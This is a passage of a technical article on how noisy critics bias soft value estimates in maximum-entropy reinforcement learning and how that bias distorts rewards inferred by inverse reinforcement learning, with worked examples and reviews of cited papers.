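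Suppose the steering angle ranges from 0 to 1 and α = 1. A tenth of the range has a Q-value of 0, and the rest has a Q-value of −3. The true soft value is log(0.1 + 0.9e^−3) ≈ −1.93. An algorithm that samples ten angles uniformly misses the good tenth altogether 35% of the time, and then estimates a soft value of −3. Now let the critic also make errors of ±1, independently for the good tenth and for the rest. The average errors in the soft value are:

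| Sampled angles | Perfect critic | Noisy critic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.21 | −0.10 |
| 100 | −0.02 | +0.17 |
| Exact integral | 0 | +0.19 |

With ten samples, the downward error from sampling outweighs the upward bias from the critic, but the upward bias dominates with a hundred. A practitioner who increased the number of samples, N, to make planning more accurate would see the net error change sign and grow. The two errors partly cancel at small N by coincidence, since one depends on N and the other on the quality of the critic.

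Soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm for continuous actions, avoids the integral by training a separate policy network, π_φ. It draws one action a from π_φ and estimates the soft value as Q(s,a) − α log π_φ(a|s). *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* points out that if π_φ exactly matched π̂, the soft policy for the critic's current Q-values, every action would give the same estimate, equal to the soft value. If π_φ still differs from π̂, the estimate is too low on average by α KL(π_φ ‖ π̂). Drawing more actions does not reduce this shortfall.

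### Optimism about transitions

Another kind of optimism comes from an older way of deriving soft control. Levine describes a probabilistic model in which each step is either "optimal" or not, with a probability that rises exponentially with the reward. Conditioning on every step being optimal produces a policy. With α = 1 and no discounting, the corresponding backup is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log E[exp(V(s'))]

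The overestimation bias is often confused with the optimism that comes from backing up next-state values as log E[exp V(s')]. The soft backup uses E[V(s')] instead. The two are equal when transitions are deterministic, but when transitions are random, the log-expectation gives too much weight to lucky outcomes.

Suppose a shortcut leads with equal probability to a state with soft value 0 or one with soft value −10, while a safe road always leads to a state with soft value −2. The immediate rewards are equal. The shortcut's expected next value is −5, so the soft backup ranks the safe road higher. The log-expectation backup gives the shortcut log(0.5 + 0.5e^−10) ≈ −0.69 and ranks it above the safe road. Conditioning on success has changed the assumed transitions as well as the policy, raising the good outcome's probability from 50% to 99.995%.

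Levine removes optimism about transitions by holding the transition probabilities fixed and optimising only the policy, which recovers the ordinary soft backup. The maximum causal entropy model already does this. This optimism is easy to distinguish from b(s) because it persists with a perfect critic and unlimited samples, and disappears if the environment is deterministic.

### Deliberate optimism in K-learning

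Some algorithms overestimate on purpose. An agent exploring an unfamiliar environment benefits from trying actions whose values it does not know, and optimistic estimates make it do so. O'Donoghue (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, builds an algorithm called K-learning on this idea. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each unknown Q-value, X_a, and replaces it with

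α log E[exp(X_a/α)]

which is at least the mean of X_a, by Jensen's inequality. For a normal distribution with variance σ², it is the mean plus σ²/(2α). The agent then takes the log-sum-exp of these raised values. O'Donoghue proves that the result is at least the expected value of the best action.

For two actions with independent normal distributions of mean 0 and variance 1, and α = 1, each raised value is 0.5 and their log-sum-exp is 1.19, which is an upper bound on the better action's expected value of 0.56. The agent can choose α to minimize this bound, which gives 1.18 at α ≈ 0.85. The temperature controls exploration in K-learning, whereas in IRL it describes the demonstrator.

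The upward bias can be confused with K-learning's exploration bonus because that bonus, σ²/(2α), is also the upper bound on b(s) for Gaussian errors. K-learning raises the estimate of every uncertain action, whereas noise in a critic raises some estimates and lowers others. If the error makes an untried action look bad, the soft policy will tend to avoid it and may never collect the data that would correct the mistake. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) finds that the crucial difference between K-learning and soft Q-learning is K-learning's explicit use of this uncertainty. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) reports that agents that ignore this uncertainty can need exponential time to solve even small problems.

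Even a well-calibrated exploration bonus does not belong in the values that the inner loop of IRL uses to explain the demonstrations. A commuter who has driven the same roads for years has little reason to explore them, so a planner that added the bonus would predict detours she does not want to make.

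## Why the bias gathers in rarely visited states and how it spreads

The upward bias in a state depends on the variance of the critic's errors there, which depends on how much data the critic has. If the Q-value of action a is an average of n_a independent samples with variance σ², the small-noise formula becomes

b(s) ≈ (σ²/2α) Σ_a π(a)(1 − π(a)) / n_a

Doubling every count halves the bias. Take a state with two equally good actions, visits split evenly between them, and normally distributed samples with a standard deviation of 2. The exact biases are:

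| Visits to the state | Log-sum-exp, α = 1 | Log-sum-exp, α = 0.1 | Hard maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.05 |

At temperature α = 1, the bias after 10 visits is about 86 times the bias after 1,000, close to the factor of 100 that the formula predicts. At α = 0.1, it is only about 26 times as large, because the errors after few visits are much larger than α. The log-sum-exp then behaves like the hard maximum, whose bias falls as 1/√n. Once the errors are smaller than α, the bias falls as 1/n.

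Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, prove a lower bound with the slower rate for Q-learning with the hard maximum. Their agent first chooses left or right, for no reward, and then picks one of k actions whose rewards are normally distributed with the same mean and a standard deviation of σ. If the agent has tried each action about N times, its estimate for the first choice is too high on average by at least

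γσ √(log k) / √(πN log 2)

Suppose the right-hand side has ten actions with a mean reward of −0.1 and σ = 5, while the left-hand side has a mean reward of +0.1 and almost no noise. With γ = 0.9, left is better by 0.18. After 25 samples of each action on the right, the bias there is at least 0.93 by the bound, so right looks clearly better. The bias would still exceed the true gap after 600 samples of each action.

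The proof assumes a table of Q-values and noisy rewards. In IRL, the algorithm computes the candidate reward, so the noise must instead come from random transitions and the critic's fit. Döring and colleagues note that normally distributed approximation errors would add to the variance in their result.

### What counts as a sample

A state can have many visits and still have a badly estimated action. If the critic's data come from the soft policy itself, action a receives about nπ(a) of the n visits. Substituting this into the formula cancels π(a) and leaves

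b(s) ≈ (|A| − 1)σ² / (2αn)

where |A| is the number of actions. The choice probabilities have dropped out. A dominant action protects against the bias when all actions have equally accurate estimates, but a soft policy collects little data on the actions it rarely takes, and their larger errors exactly offset their smaller weight. The number of actions also matters more than it does at a fixed error variance, because the same visits have to cover all of them. The approximation fails if some action has only a visit or two, since its error is then unlikely to be small compared with α.

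The 1/n rate also requires the critic to weight all its samples equally. Many critics use a fixed learning rate, which gradually reduces the weight of old samples. With independent targets and a learning rate of 0.1, the variance of a tabular estimate levels off at σ²/19, so the estimate is about as accurate after a hundred visits as after a thousand. A neural critic can also generalize from similar states, which can make its estimate for a state with ten visits more accurate than the count suggests. For a state with no visits, the network's error is not guaranteed to have a mean of zero.

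### Rare in the critic's data or rare in the demonstrations

The counts above refer to the data that train the critic. The demonstrations, which are often a separate dataset, supply the demonstrator's visits, the first term of the likelihood gradient. A state can be rare in one dataset and common in the other.

Suppose the critic for the commute trains in a traffic simulator that starts each trip at a random place. An industrial estate on the edge of town might appear 1,000 times in the simulator and never in the driver's 100 mornings. With the noise level in the table, the bias in the estate's estimated value would be about 0.002. The critic has plenty of data on the estate, but the demonstrations show only that the driver stayed away. Any direct update to the estate's reward therefore comes from the learner's visits.

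Suppose the critic trains on the logs of delivery vans that crossed the junction between the bridge and the tunnel only ten times. The driver went through that junction on 70 mornings, so the demonstrations contain plenty of information about her preferences there, but the critic's estimates are still poor. A bias of 0.2 at the junction adds 0.18 to the Q-value of driving into town and raises the modelled probability of doing so from 62% to 66%. The gradient would then compare the driver with a learner whose behaviour is partly due to noise.

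Some offline methods train the critic on the demonstrations alone, so states that are rare in the demonstrations are also rare in the critic's training data. The states that the demonstrator avoided then have both the noisiest values and the least evidence about their reward.

### Accumulation through repeated backups

A soft backup adds γb(s') to the Q-value of an action that leads to state s'. The next backup carries this error one step further back and adds a new one. If b is the same in every state, the average error e in the Q-values settles where e = γ(e + b), which gives

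e = γb / (1 − γ)

For b = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the overestimate is 0.99 × 0.2 / 0.01 = 19.8, about half of which builds up in the first 69 backups. The critic's Q-values end up far too high, but all by the same amount, so the soft policy computed from their averages is exactly right.

For an uneven b, write Q̄ for the average Q-values once they have settled and V̄ for the soft values of those averages. If each backup's new errors have mean zero, then

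Q̄(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V̄(s') + b(s')]

where b is the bias measured around Q̄. These are the soft Bellman equations for a reward of r(s,a) + γE[b(s')]. On average, then, a noisy critic plans like an exact one that receives a bonus for entering states it knows little about. The bonus accumulates along a path just as a real reward would.

*Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* first considers a single state, where noise does the most damage when the gap in value between two actions is about as large as the noise. The agent rarely misjudges a larger gap and loses little by misjudging a smaller one. The paper then points out that bias also passes between states, so even a clearly worse action can look best if it leads into a highly biased region.

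Suppose a scenic route to work is truly worse than the direct road by 3, so that at α = 1 the soft policy takes it 5% of the time. The scenic route passes through 20 junctions in a row, each with two equally good exits that lead to the next junction. The critic has little data on any of them, and each has a bias of 0.2. The direct road has plenty of data and almost no bias. With γ = 0.99, the junctions add

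0.2 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99²⁰) ≈ 3.6

to the Q-value of the scenic route. It now looks better than the direct road by 0.6, and the soft policy takes it 65% of the time. The bias at each junction is small compared with the gap of 3, and better data about the choice at home would not help, because the error comes from further along the route.

The same sum shows that even a constant b can be harmful. If episodes end and the critic assigns zero value to everything after the end, a route with more decisions accumulates more bias than a shorter one. A constant b produces the harmless shift of 19.8 only if every path accumulates the bias forever.

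### Experiments on accumulation

Most of the evidence on how the bias accumulates concerns the hard maximum. The argument about how it spreads also applies to the log-sum-exp, because with either operator, an error shared by all actions in a state passes in full to the state's value. The sizes of the bias found for the hard maximum apply to the log-sum-exp only when the temperature is low compared with the noise.

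In *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator*, Omura, Ota and colleagues (2025) injected the noise themselves, so the cause of the bias is unambiguous. They used a five-state problem with γ = 0.9, in which the agent makes at most two choices per episode, and stored the Q-values in a table. Before each backup, they added normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation 0.3 to the next state's Q-values. One version of the critic backed up the maximum of these noisy values, and another backed up their average under the current policy.

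With the maximum, the Q-values at the first choice rose quickly and settled above the true optimum. With the average, they rose more slowly, but the noise barely affected them because it cancels in a linear backup. The Q-values at the last choice stayed accurate in both versions because no noisy estimate follows them. The overestimation grew when Omura and colleagues increased the noise and shrank when they widened the gap between the final rewards.

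The problem is too short to show compounding over many steps, but it does show that further training will not remove the bias if each backup adds new noise. For two tied actions, noise of this size raises the hard maximum by 0.17 on average, but the log-sum-exp at α = 1 by only 0.02. A planner for maximum-entropy IRL would probably overestimate much less in the same experiment, unless its temperature were low.

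### The Gumbel error model

Repeated backups may also change the shape of the errors. Garg and colleagues model this with a set of independent critics whose new errors have mean zero at every round. Each backup takes a maximum over the noisy results of the previous one. By the extreme value theorem, the largest of many independent draws from a distribution with exponential tails approaches a Gumbel distribution after suitable rescaling. Since the maximum of Gumbel variables is also Gumbel, they conclude that errors in Q-learning should approach this skewed shape and keep it. They extend the argument to soft backups through the equivalence with Gumbel taste shocks.

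For deterministic transitions and independent errors, their model also describes what happens to a single burst of noise. If the Q-values start with Gumbel errors of scale β, one backup with the hard maximum produces Gumbel errors of scale γβ. Each further backup shrinks the scale by another factor of γ, and the Q-values eventually converge to the correct ones. At γ = 0.99, the scale takes 69 backups to halve. The bias lasts only if new noise keeps entering the Q-values, as it does when training on new samples.

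The theorem applies only loosely to real critics. It describes the maximum as the number of draws grows without limit, but many problems have only a few actions per state, and discounting keeps shrinking older errors relative to new ones. When transitions are random, the backup also averages over next states, and an average of Gumbel variables is not Gumbel. Garg and colleagues expect some mixture of Gumbel and normal errors in that case and leave its form open.

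To test the shape, they ran soft actor-critic on simulated robots for 100,000 steps and recorded the Bellman error, r + γQ(s',a') − Q(s,a), every 5,000 steps, where a' is the policy's average action in the next state. They left out the entropy term and clipped extreme values before fitting the curves. The errors were skewed, and a Gumbel curve fitted them well for the Cheetah and Walker robots but less well for Hopper.

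This is the only one of these experiments on a soft method. The skew in its Bellman errors is consistent with repeated maximization but does not measure how much overestimation accumulates, because a Bellman error compares the critic with its own next estimate, not with the true value. If every Q-value were 19.8 too high at γ = 0.99, the Bellman error would change by only −0.198, since most of the shift cancels between the two terms. Soft actor-critic also trained with the smaller of two critics' estimates, which pushes values down.

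### When the bias corrects itself

An agent that collects its own data can reduce some of this bias. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* describes a loop that arises when exploration is close to greedy. Noise inflates the estimated value of a state, which leads the agent to visit it. The visits reduce the variance of the estimates there, and the lower variance reduces the bias.

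In the scenic-route example, the inflated value makes the learner take the route 65% of the time. Each trip visits all 20 junctions. Once each junction has ten times as many visits as before, its bias falls to about 0.02, the total inflation to 0.36, and the probability of taking the route to about 7%. In IRL, these visits stay useful when the candidate reward changes, because the algorithm can recompute the reward for every stored transition.

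The paper argues that this loop exists but does not isolate it experimentally. Its main grid-world experiments draw states and actions at random, so an inflated value cannot lead to more visits. Omura and colleagues provide indirect evidence from ten simulated locomotion tasks. They trained soft actor-critic with a loss that penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, which pushes the critic towards the maximum. A stronger push produced more overestimation relative to the returns the agent actually earned, and more varied behaviour early in training. After 15,000 steps, the policy's average entropy was 6.8 with the ordinary loss, 7.4 with a moderate push and 8.3 with a strong one. By 200,000 steps, the difference between the ordinary loss and the strong push had shrunk from 1.5 to about 0.55.

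The average final score was 731 with the moderate push and 588 with the strong one, compared with 658 for ordinary soft actor-critic. Some optimism apparently raised the score, but a lot of it lowered the score. However, higher entropy means only that the actions were more varied, so it does not establish that the agents went to the states with the most inflated values.

The correction can also be slow. Döring and colleagues built a 4 × 4 grid with a patch of cells where rewards are low and very noisy. Q-learning overestimated the actions that lead into the patch and those that stay in it, so the agent did much of its exploration there. With the hard maximum, halving the bias takes four times as many samples, and the agent collects them where rewards are low. A learner with a soft policy and a high temperature favours overestimated states less strongly, so it spends less time in them but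 also corrects their values more slowly.

With a fixed dataset, the loop breaks at its second step. The inflated value still changes the policy, but the policy visits the state only in the planner's calculations, which adds no samples. If the dataset contains ten visits, the variance remains that of ten visits however long training lasts. Further passes over the data fit the same ten outcomes more closely, including their noise. Garg and colleagues note that online agents can correct excessive optimism by collecting more data, while offline agents cannot. They add that offline critics often have to evaluate actions missing from the dataset, where the errors can be especially large.

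In IRL, an algorithm with a simulator can send the learner into the states it overestimates and observe what follows. Without a simulator, the algorithm has to rely on the demonstrations, and a competent driver's demonstrations will contain few samples of the states that good drivers avoid.

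## Which way the inferred reward moves

A noisy critic overvalues states where it has little data, so the learner visits them too often. When the algorithm fits the reward by comparing the learner's visits with the demonstrator's, the inferred reward in those states ends up too low, because the likelihood gradient lowers the reward of anything the learner does more often than the demonstrator.

### A worked example

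Suppose an agent chooses between Left and Right, then between two more actions, and the episode ends. All true rewards are 0, γ = 1 and α = 1. The state after each first choice has a true soft value of log 2 ≈ 0.693, so the demonstrator goes Right half the time. The critic's values are exact after Left, but its Q-values after Right have independent errors of ±1, which give the upward bias of 0.217 derived earlier.

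The average Q-value is 0.693 for Left and 0.910 for Right, so the biased learner goes Right 55.4% of the time. The gradient with respect to the reward for Right is 0.5 − 0.554 = −0.054, so the algorithm lowers this reward until it reaches −0.217. The Q-value of Right is then −0.217 + 0.910 = 0.693, and the learner matches the demonstrator.

A planner with exact values would go Right only 44.6% of the time under this reward. The inferred reward implies a mild dislike of Right, although the demonstrator is indifferent.

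The training record would not show the mistake, because the algorithm's own gradient is zero at −0.217. The true likelihood gradient there, computed with an exact learner, is 0.5 − 0.446 = +0.054.

If the algorithm can change every reward, it spreads the correction across them. Gradient ascent from zero assigns about −0.072 to Right and −0.036 to each action after it, and about +0.072 and +0.036 to the corresponding actions on the left. The total reward still favours Left by 0.217, and an exact planner goes Right 44.6% of the time.

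### The general form

The same cancellation happens in any environment. On average, a noisy critic plans like an exact one that receives a bonus of γE[b(s')], so for a candidate reward r̂ its average Q-values settle at

Q̄(s,a) = r̂(s,a) + γ E[V̄(s') + b(s')]

Treat b as a fixed function of the state, and suppose the algorithm finds a reward for which the policy computed from Q̄ matches the demonstrator in every state. Two soft policies are equal only if Q̄(s,a) − V̄(s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) for every action, where Q and V are the demonstrator's true values. It follows that Q̄(s,a) = Q(s,a) + c(s) and V̄(s) = V(s) + c(s) for some function c. Kang states the same fact as a lemma: fitting behaviour determines the Q-values only up to a shift in each state. Substituting these into the first equation gives

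r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) − γE[b(s')] + c(s) − γE[c(s')]

The terms in c are potential-based shaping with Φ = −c, so behaviour does not determine c. With c = 0, the inferred reward is r(s,a) − γE[b(s')], which penalizes the agent for entering a poorly known state. With c = −b, it is r(s,a) − b(s), which penalizes the agent for being in one. Both rewards imply the same behaviour in the environment where the algorithm fitted them.

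We can treat b as fixed unless the critic's noise changes with the reward. Shifting all the Q-values in a state by the same amount does not change that state's bias, so at the solution b(s) is the bias around the true Q-values.

Requiring the reward to depend only on the state removes most of the freedom to reshape it. According to Kang, behaviour determines such a reward up to a constant when only constant potentials produce a shaping term that is the same for every action. The inferred reward is then r(s) − b(s) plus a constant. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, favour state-only rewards for use in new environments because they are less sensitive to the dynamics of the demonstrator's environment. But the penalty −b(s) would carry over to the new environment with the rest of the reward, even if the new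 planner had excellent data on the penalized states.

The penalty can be large when a path passes through many poorly known states. In the scenic-route example, bias adds 3.6 to the route's value, so the inferred reward along the route has to be 3.6 lower in total to compensate. An exact planner using that reward would value the route at 6.6 less than the direct road, instead of 3 less, and would take it about once in 700 mornings instead of once in 21.

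### When the penalty is harmless

If the penalty b is the same in every state and episodes never end, it has no effect on behaviour, because subtracting b from every reward is potential-based shaping with a constant potential of b/(1 − γ). A constant b also has no effect if every episode has the same number of steps, since the total penalty is the same whatever the agent does.

When episodes differ in length, the bias can change which behavior the inferred reward favors. Suppose a driver is indifferent between two routes, one with 3 decisions and the other with 10. With b = 0.2 at every decision and γ = 1, the inferred reward penalizes the longer route by an extra 1.4, and an exact planner takes it 20% of the time instead of 50%. An analyst would wrongly conclude that the driver was in a hurry. The same penalty could be worse for a robot that has to keep its balance, because if the episode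 ends when the robot falls, a penalty on every step makes falling more attractive.

An uneven b changes behaviour even when all episodes have the same length. The penalty is largest in states where the critic has little data, even if the demonstrations cover those states well. In the commute example, it would be largest at the junction that the delivery vans rarely crossed, although the driver uses that junction regularly.

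### Rewards with few parameters

The proof assumes a reward flexible enough to match the demonstrator everywhere, but many rewards are weighted sums of a few features, such as distance or road surface. For these rewards, Gleave and Toyer derive the weights as Lagrange multipliers, one per feature. Each multiplier enforces the constraint that the learner's expected total of that feature equals the demonstrator's. The weight falls when the learner's total is higher than the demonstrator's.

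A shared weight spreads the penalty to states where the critic is accurate. Suppose the reward has one weight for unpaved roads, and the driver starts half her trips in each of two villages. In both villages she is indifferent between a paved and an unpaved road, so the true weight is 0. The critic is accurate in one village, where it has plenty of data, but overvalues the unpaved road by 0.217 in the other.

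Only the total number of unpaved trips has to match, so the weight settles at about −0.11. The learner then takes the unpaved road 47.3% of the time in the first village and 52.7% in the second. With this weight, an exact planner would take it 47.3% of the time in both. The penalty is half as large as before, but it now applies to every unpaved road, including those the critic values correctly.

### Rare actions

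Noise also affects the learner's policy without passing through a backup. Suppose the demonstrator takes one of two actions 10% of the time, so the action's log-odds are log(0.1/0.9) ≈ −2.20, and noise in the critic raises or lowers these log-odds by 1 with equal chance. The learner then takes the action either 23.2% or 3.9% of the time, which averages 13.6%. The log-odds are right on average, but the average probability is too high because the same change in log-odds raises a small probability more than it lowers it.

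The learner takes the rare action too often, so the gradient lowers that action's reward. With α = 1, the average probability of taking it returns to 10% once its reward has fallen by about 0.37 relative to the other action. Under the new reward, an exact planner would take the rare action 7.1% of the time.

Small noise with variance v in the log-odds changes the inferred reward of an action with probability p by about α(p − ½)v relative to the other action. The change is zero when both actions are equally likely and positive when p is above one half. Noise therefore exaggerates any preference the demonstrator has in that state.

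This effect can be much larger than b(s), the bias in the state's soft value. Suppose the critic's data come from the soft policy itself, with 100 visits to the state and samples with a standard deviation of 2. The rare action then has about 10 samples, and its inferred reward falls by about 0.18, while b(s) is only about 0.02. Unlike the rare-action effect, which is confined to that action, b(s) accumulates along a path.

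### Errors that stay fixed during training

The calculations so far assume that the critic's noise keeps changing during training, so that the reward responds to the average noise. This may not hold for an offline critic, because it fits the same data after every reward update and its error may stay close to some fixed value ε(s,a).

A sufficiently flexible reward can then cancel the error directly. The critic's Q-values are r̂(s,a) + γE[V̂(s')] + ε(s,a), and they match the demonstrator's when

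r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) − ε(s,a)

up to shaping. If the errors average zero across possible datasets, so do the errors in the reward, and there is no systematic penalty.

The noisy reward can still mislead a planner that uses it later. In the Left/Right example, the two actions on the right would have inferred rewards of +1 or −1 instead of 0. An exact planner takes the soft maximum over these rewards, which averages 0.910 across datasets, so it goes Right about 55% of the time. The inferred reward therefore draws the planner towards the poorly known state here, even though none of the individual rewards is too high on average.

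The reward can absorb the errors in this way only if the demonstrations cover the state well and the reward can differ between actions in that state. A state-only reward can't cancel an error that affects only one action. In the example, the state-only reward on the right is −1 if both errors are positive, +1 if both are negative, and −0.434 if they differ. The average is again −0.217, but the inferred reward rises by 1 in a quarter of datasets. The bias predicts the average over many runs, and a single run can easily go the other way.

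### Reading a reward out of Q-values

Some methods skip the inner loop. They fit Q-values directly to the demonstrations and then recover the reward by rearranging the soft Bellman equation:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')]

This step is the reward readout. IQ-Learn is a well-known example. Kang shows that its objective, apart from a regulariser, is the likelihood of the demonstrated actions under the soft policy for Q.

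Whether the inferred reward in a readout is too high or too low depends on where the Q-values came from and which soft value the analyst subtracts. The Left/Right example, where the true reward for Right is 0, covers all four combinations.

| Source of the Q-value for Right | Soft value subtracted | Reward read out |
|---|---|---|
| Biased backups under the true reward (0.910) | Unbiased (0.693) | +0.217 |
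| Biased backups under the true reward (0.910) | Biased (0.910) | 0 |
| Fitted to behaviour (0.693) | Unbiased (0.693) | 0 |
| Fitted to behaviour (0.693) | Biased (0.910) | −0.217 |

The original claim is correct when the Q-values come from biased backups under a given reward and the analyst subtracts an unbiased soft value. In general, the error in the inferred reward is then +γE[b(s')], so actions that lead to poorly known states appear too rewarding. This could happen with SQIL, an imitation method that Zeng and colleagues describe as training a soft Q-function with a reward of 1 for matching the demonstrations and 0 for everything else. If an analyst averaged the Q-values of many such critics before taking the log-sum-exp, the averages would still contain the bias from every backup, but the log-sum-exp would add almost no new bias, so the inferred reward would be too high.

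Subtracting the same biased soft value that trained the critic removes the error. The bias enters the Q-value once and leaves once.

Q-values fitted to behaviour have no backup bias. But if the fits are noisy but correct on average, their log-sum-exp at the next state s' is too high by b(s') on average, so the inferred reward is too low by γE[b(s')]. The inner loop produces the same error.

Estimating action probabilities by counting can also cause this error, even without a neural network. Economists often estimate the soft value from an anchor action, whose reward they assume they know. Kang's version, with the temperature restored, is V(s) = Q(s,a) − α log π(a|s), where a is the anchor action and the analyst estimates π(a|s) by how often it appears in the data. Because −log is convex, errors in this frequency raise the estimated soft value on average. With two equally likely actions, ten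 observations and α = 1, the estimate is too high by about 0.06 on average, excluding the one dataset in 1,024 in which the anchor action never appears and the formula gives infinity. The inferred rewards of actions that lead to this state are then too low by γ times this overestimate.

The empirical-risk method that Kang recommends uses a separate regression to predict the soft value of the next state. The regression averages over random transitions, but its target is still the log-sum-exp of estimated Q-values, so it reproduces any bias in those estimates.

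Any set of Q-values, however inaccurate, satisfies the soft Bellman equation for the reward read out of it, provided the expectation over next states is exact. Satisfying the equation for that reward is therefore no evidence that the reward is accurate. Kang notes that the fitted Q-values satisfy the equation for the read-out reward by construction, whereas Zeng and colleagues criticize IQ-Learn because its Q-function does not strictly satisfy the equation. These claims appear to conflict, but they are compatible because the same Q-values may be far from satisfying the equation for the demonstrator's reward.

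Some errors in the inferred rewards cancel when a planner uses them together. If an analyst gives an exact planner all the rewards inferred from one noisy critic, the planner reproduces that critic's Q-values. In the example, it goes Right half the time, because the noisy rewards after Right offset the low reward on Right itself. The bias reappears if the analyst averages rewards over many critics. The later rewards then average 0 while the reward for Right averages −0.217, and an exact planner goes Right only 44.6% of the time. A reward network that smooths over the noise could have a similar effect.

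### When the bias is downward

If b is negative, the penalty becomes a bonus, and the inferred reward is too high in the affected states. In the steering example, the inferred reward would be about 0.10 too high with ten sampled angles and about 0.17 too low with a hundred. Taking the smaller of two critics' estimates can also make b negative.

Deliberately penalizing value estimates has the same effect. Kang describes an offline maximum-likelihood method whose inner loop penalizes values outside the dataset to stop the critic from extrapolating wildly. If the demonstrator does visit a state outside the dataset, the penalized learner visits it too rarely, so the algorithm has to raise the reward there until it cancels the penalty. An exact planner without the penalty would then visit the state too often.

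*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) studies faster methods that can underestimate the soft value for another reason. They estimate the demonstrator's policy from the data and compute the soft value of following it, rather than solving for the optimal soft value after every reward update. As in soft actor-critic, the result is too low whenever the estimated policy differs from the soft-optimal one. For two equally good actions observed ten times in total, with α = 1, the average shortfall is about 0.05. When the reward has too few parameters to absorb the errors in the estimated policy, this shortfall would push the inferred reward up in states that the demonstrations rarely cover.

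Sanghvi and colleagues compared these faster methods with standard maximum causal entropy IRL. In a grid world whose reward had only three weights, for paths, obstacles and goals, the standard method did well with few demonstrations, while the faster ones recovered poor rewards until they had more data. In a car-control task with a separate feature for each of 10,000 states, all the methods did poorly with few demonstrations and performed about equally well once they had around 400. In another test, the faster methods ran up to 103 times as fast.

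The grid-world result is consistent with a biased soft value, but it could also come from poor estimates of how often the demonstrator visits each state. The faster methods depend on these estimates, which are unreliable when there are few demonstrations. The reward comparison measured the size of the error but not its direction, so it cannot show whether rarely visited states received too much reward.

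### States that neither side visits

The likelihood gradient does not change the reward in states that neither the demonstrator nor the learner visits. A soft policy has some chance of reaching every reachable state, but algorithms for large environments estimate the learner's visits from sampled trajectories. A state that the learner reaches once in a million trajectories will almost certainly be missing from a sample of a thousand.

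A table of rewards keeps its initial values in states that receive no gradients, whereas a reward network extrapolates from the states that do. A network that has learned a low reward for one industrial estate may assign low rewards to all industrial streets, whether or not the driver minds them. It may also assign a high reward to an unvisited road that looks like one of her favourites. The upward bias alone does not determine which of these happens.

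The bias can still affect how a state's reward reaches its final value. Suppose the learner initially visits the industrial estate and the driver never does. Every gradient step then lowers the estate's reward until the learner's samples no longer include the estate. If the critic overvalues the estate, the reward has to fall further before this happens, and the extra drop may be permanent. If the critic later becomes more accurate, the learner has even less reason to visit, and without visits from the learner or the driver, the gradient does not raise the reward again.

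### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Some published theorems appear to rule out a lasting error in the inner loop. Zeng and colleagues alternate one policy-improvement step with one reward step, so the policy is never fully optimized for the current reward. They prove that the policy nevertheless approaches the soft-optimal policy for that reward, and that the gradient of the likelihood approaches zero. With a suitable step size, their bounds on the average policy gap and the average squared gradient shrink as K^(−1/2) over K iterations. If the reward is linear in its features, the likelihood is concave, so the algorithm approaches the best possible fit.

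The theorem assumes that the distribution over states converges quickly under any policy, and that the reward changes smoothly with its parameters. The algorithm it analyses also computes the current policy's soft Q-values exactly, so b is zero from the start. The theorem therefore covers the delay between the reward and the policy, but not noise in the critic. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that exact soft Q-values are usually unavailable in practice, and their practical version uses a few updates of soft Q-learning or soft actor-critic instead.

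Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Overparameterization*, argue that requiring accurate Q-values is intractable in practice and prove a result without that requirement. Their critic is a neural network with one hidden layer of m units. At every iteration, the algorithm draws a new transition from the current policy, makes one soft Q-learning update, averages the critic's weights over all iterations so far, and takes one reward step. After K iterations, the bound on the average gap between the learner's log-probabilities and the soft-optimal ones is the sum of a term that shrinks as K^(−1/8) and an error that shrinks only as m grows.

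The theorem answers the objection that noise persists, because it covers a critic trained on samples. However, it relies on conditions that remove the noise in the limit. Every iteration supplies new data, and the learner can reach every state from every other, so no state stays rare forever. The step size is smaller for longer runs, and averaging the weights reduces the remaining noise. Zhang and colleagues also assume that soft backups remain contractions when the network represents the Q-values, and that the data are not too concentrated in certain directions of the feature space.

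The guaranteed rate is slow, since halving the K^(−1/8) term takes 256 times as many iterations. The slowest width term shrinks as m^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many hidden units. These are upper bounds, and actual training may be much faster. Zhang and colleagues used soft actor-critic and two hidden layers of 64 units in their experiments, and they list the need for a sufficiently wide network as a limitation.

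They also give a number of demonstrations that should bring the likelihood within ε of its best value with probability 1 − δ:

2 log(2/δ) / (ε²m²(1 − γ)²)

In the formula as printed, the required number of demonstrations is inversely proportional to the square of the network's width. For ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05, γ = 0.9 and 1,000 hidden units, it is about 0.07, so a single demonstration would be more than enough. Practitioners therefore can't use the formula to estimate how many demonstrations they need. Even a correct bound on the likelihood would barely constrain the reward in states the demonstrator rarely visits, because those states contribute little to the likelihood.

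An offline dataset is fixed, so it does not meet the condition that every iteration brings a new transition, and running more iterations cannot replace collecting more data. For an offline method related to that of Zeng and colleagues, Kang cites a bound on the squared error of the reward. The bound is the sum of a term that falls as N^(−1/2), where N is the size of the dataset, and an error from the estimated transition model. It assumes that transitions and rewards are linear in known features, and Kang notes that it does not extend directly to neural networks.

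## Double estimators and twin critics

The upward bias of a single noisy critic makes the inferred reward too low in states with little data. Reinforcement learning usually corrects overestimation by training a second critic. The backup then either uses one critic to choose the next action and the other to evaluate it, or takes the smaller of the two estimates. Both methods were designed for the hard maximum. With the log-sum-exp, they usually turn the upward bias into a downward one, which makes the inferred reward in those states too high.

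### Double Q-learning

Ordinary Q-learning uses the same estimates to find the best next action and to value it. Actions with positive errors are more likely to win the comparison, and the backup then includes those errors. Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, separates the two jobs by keeping two tables of Q-values, A and B. After each transition from s to s' with reward r, the algorithm does the following:

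1. It picks one table at random to update, say A.
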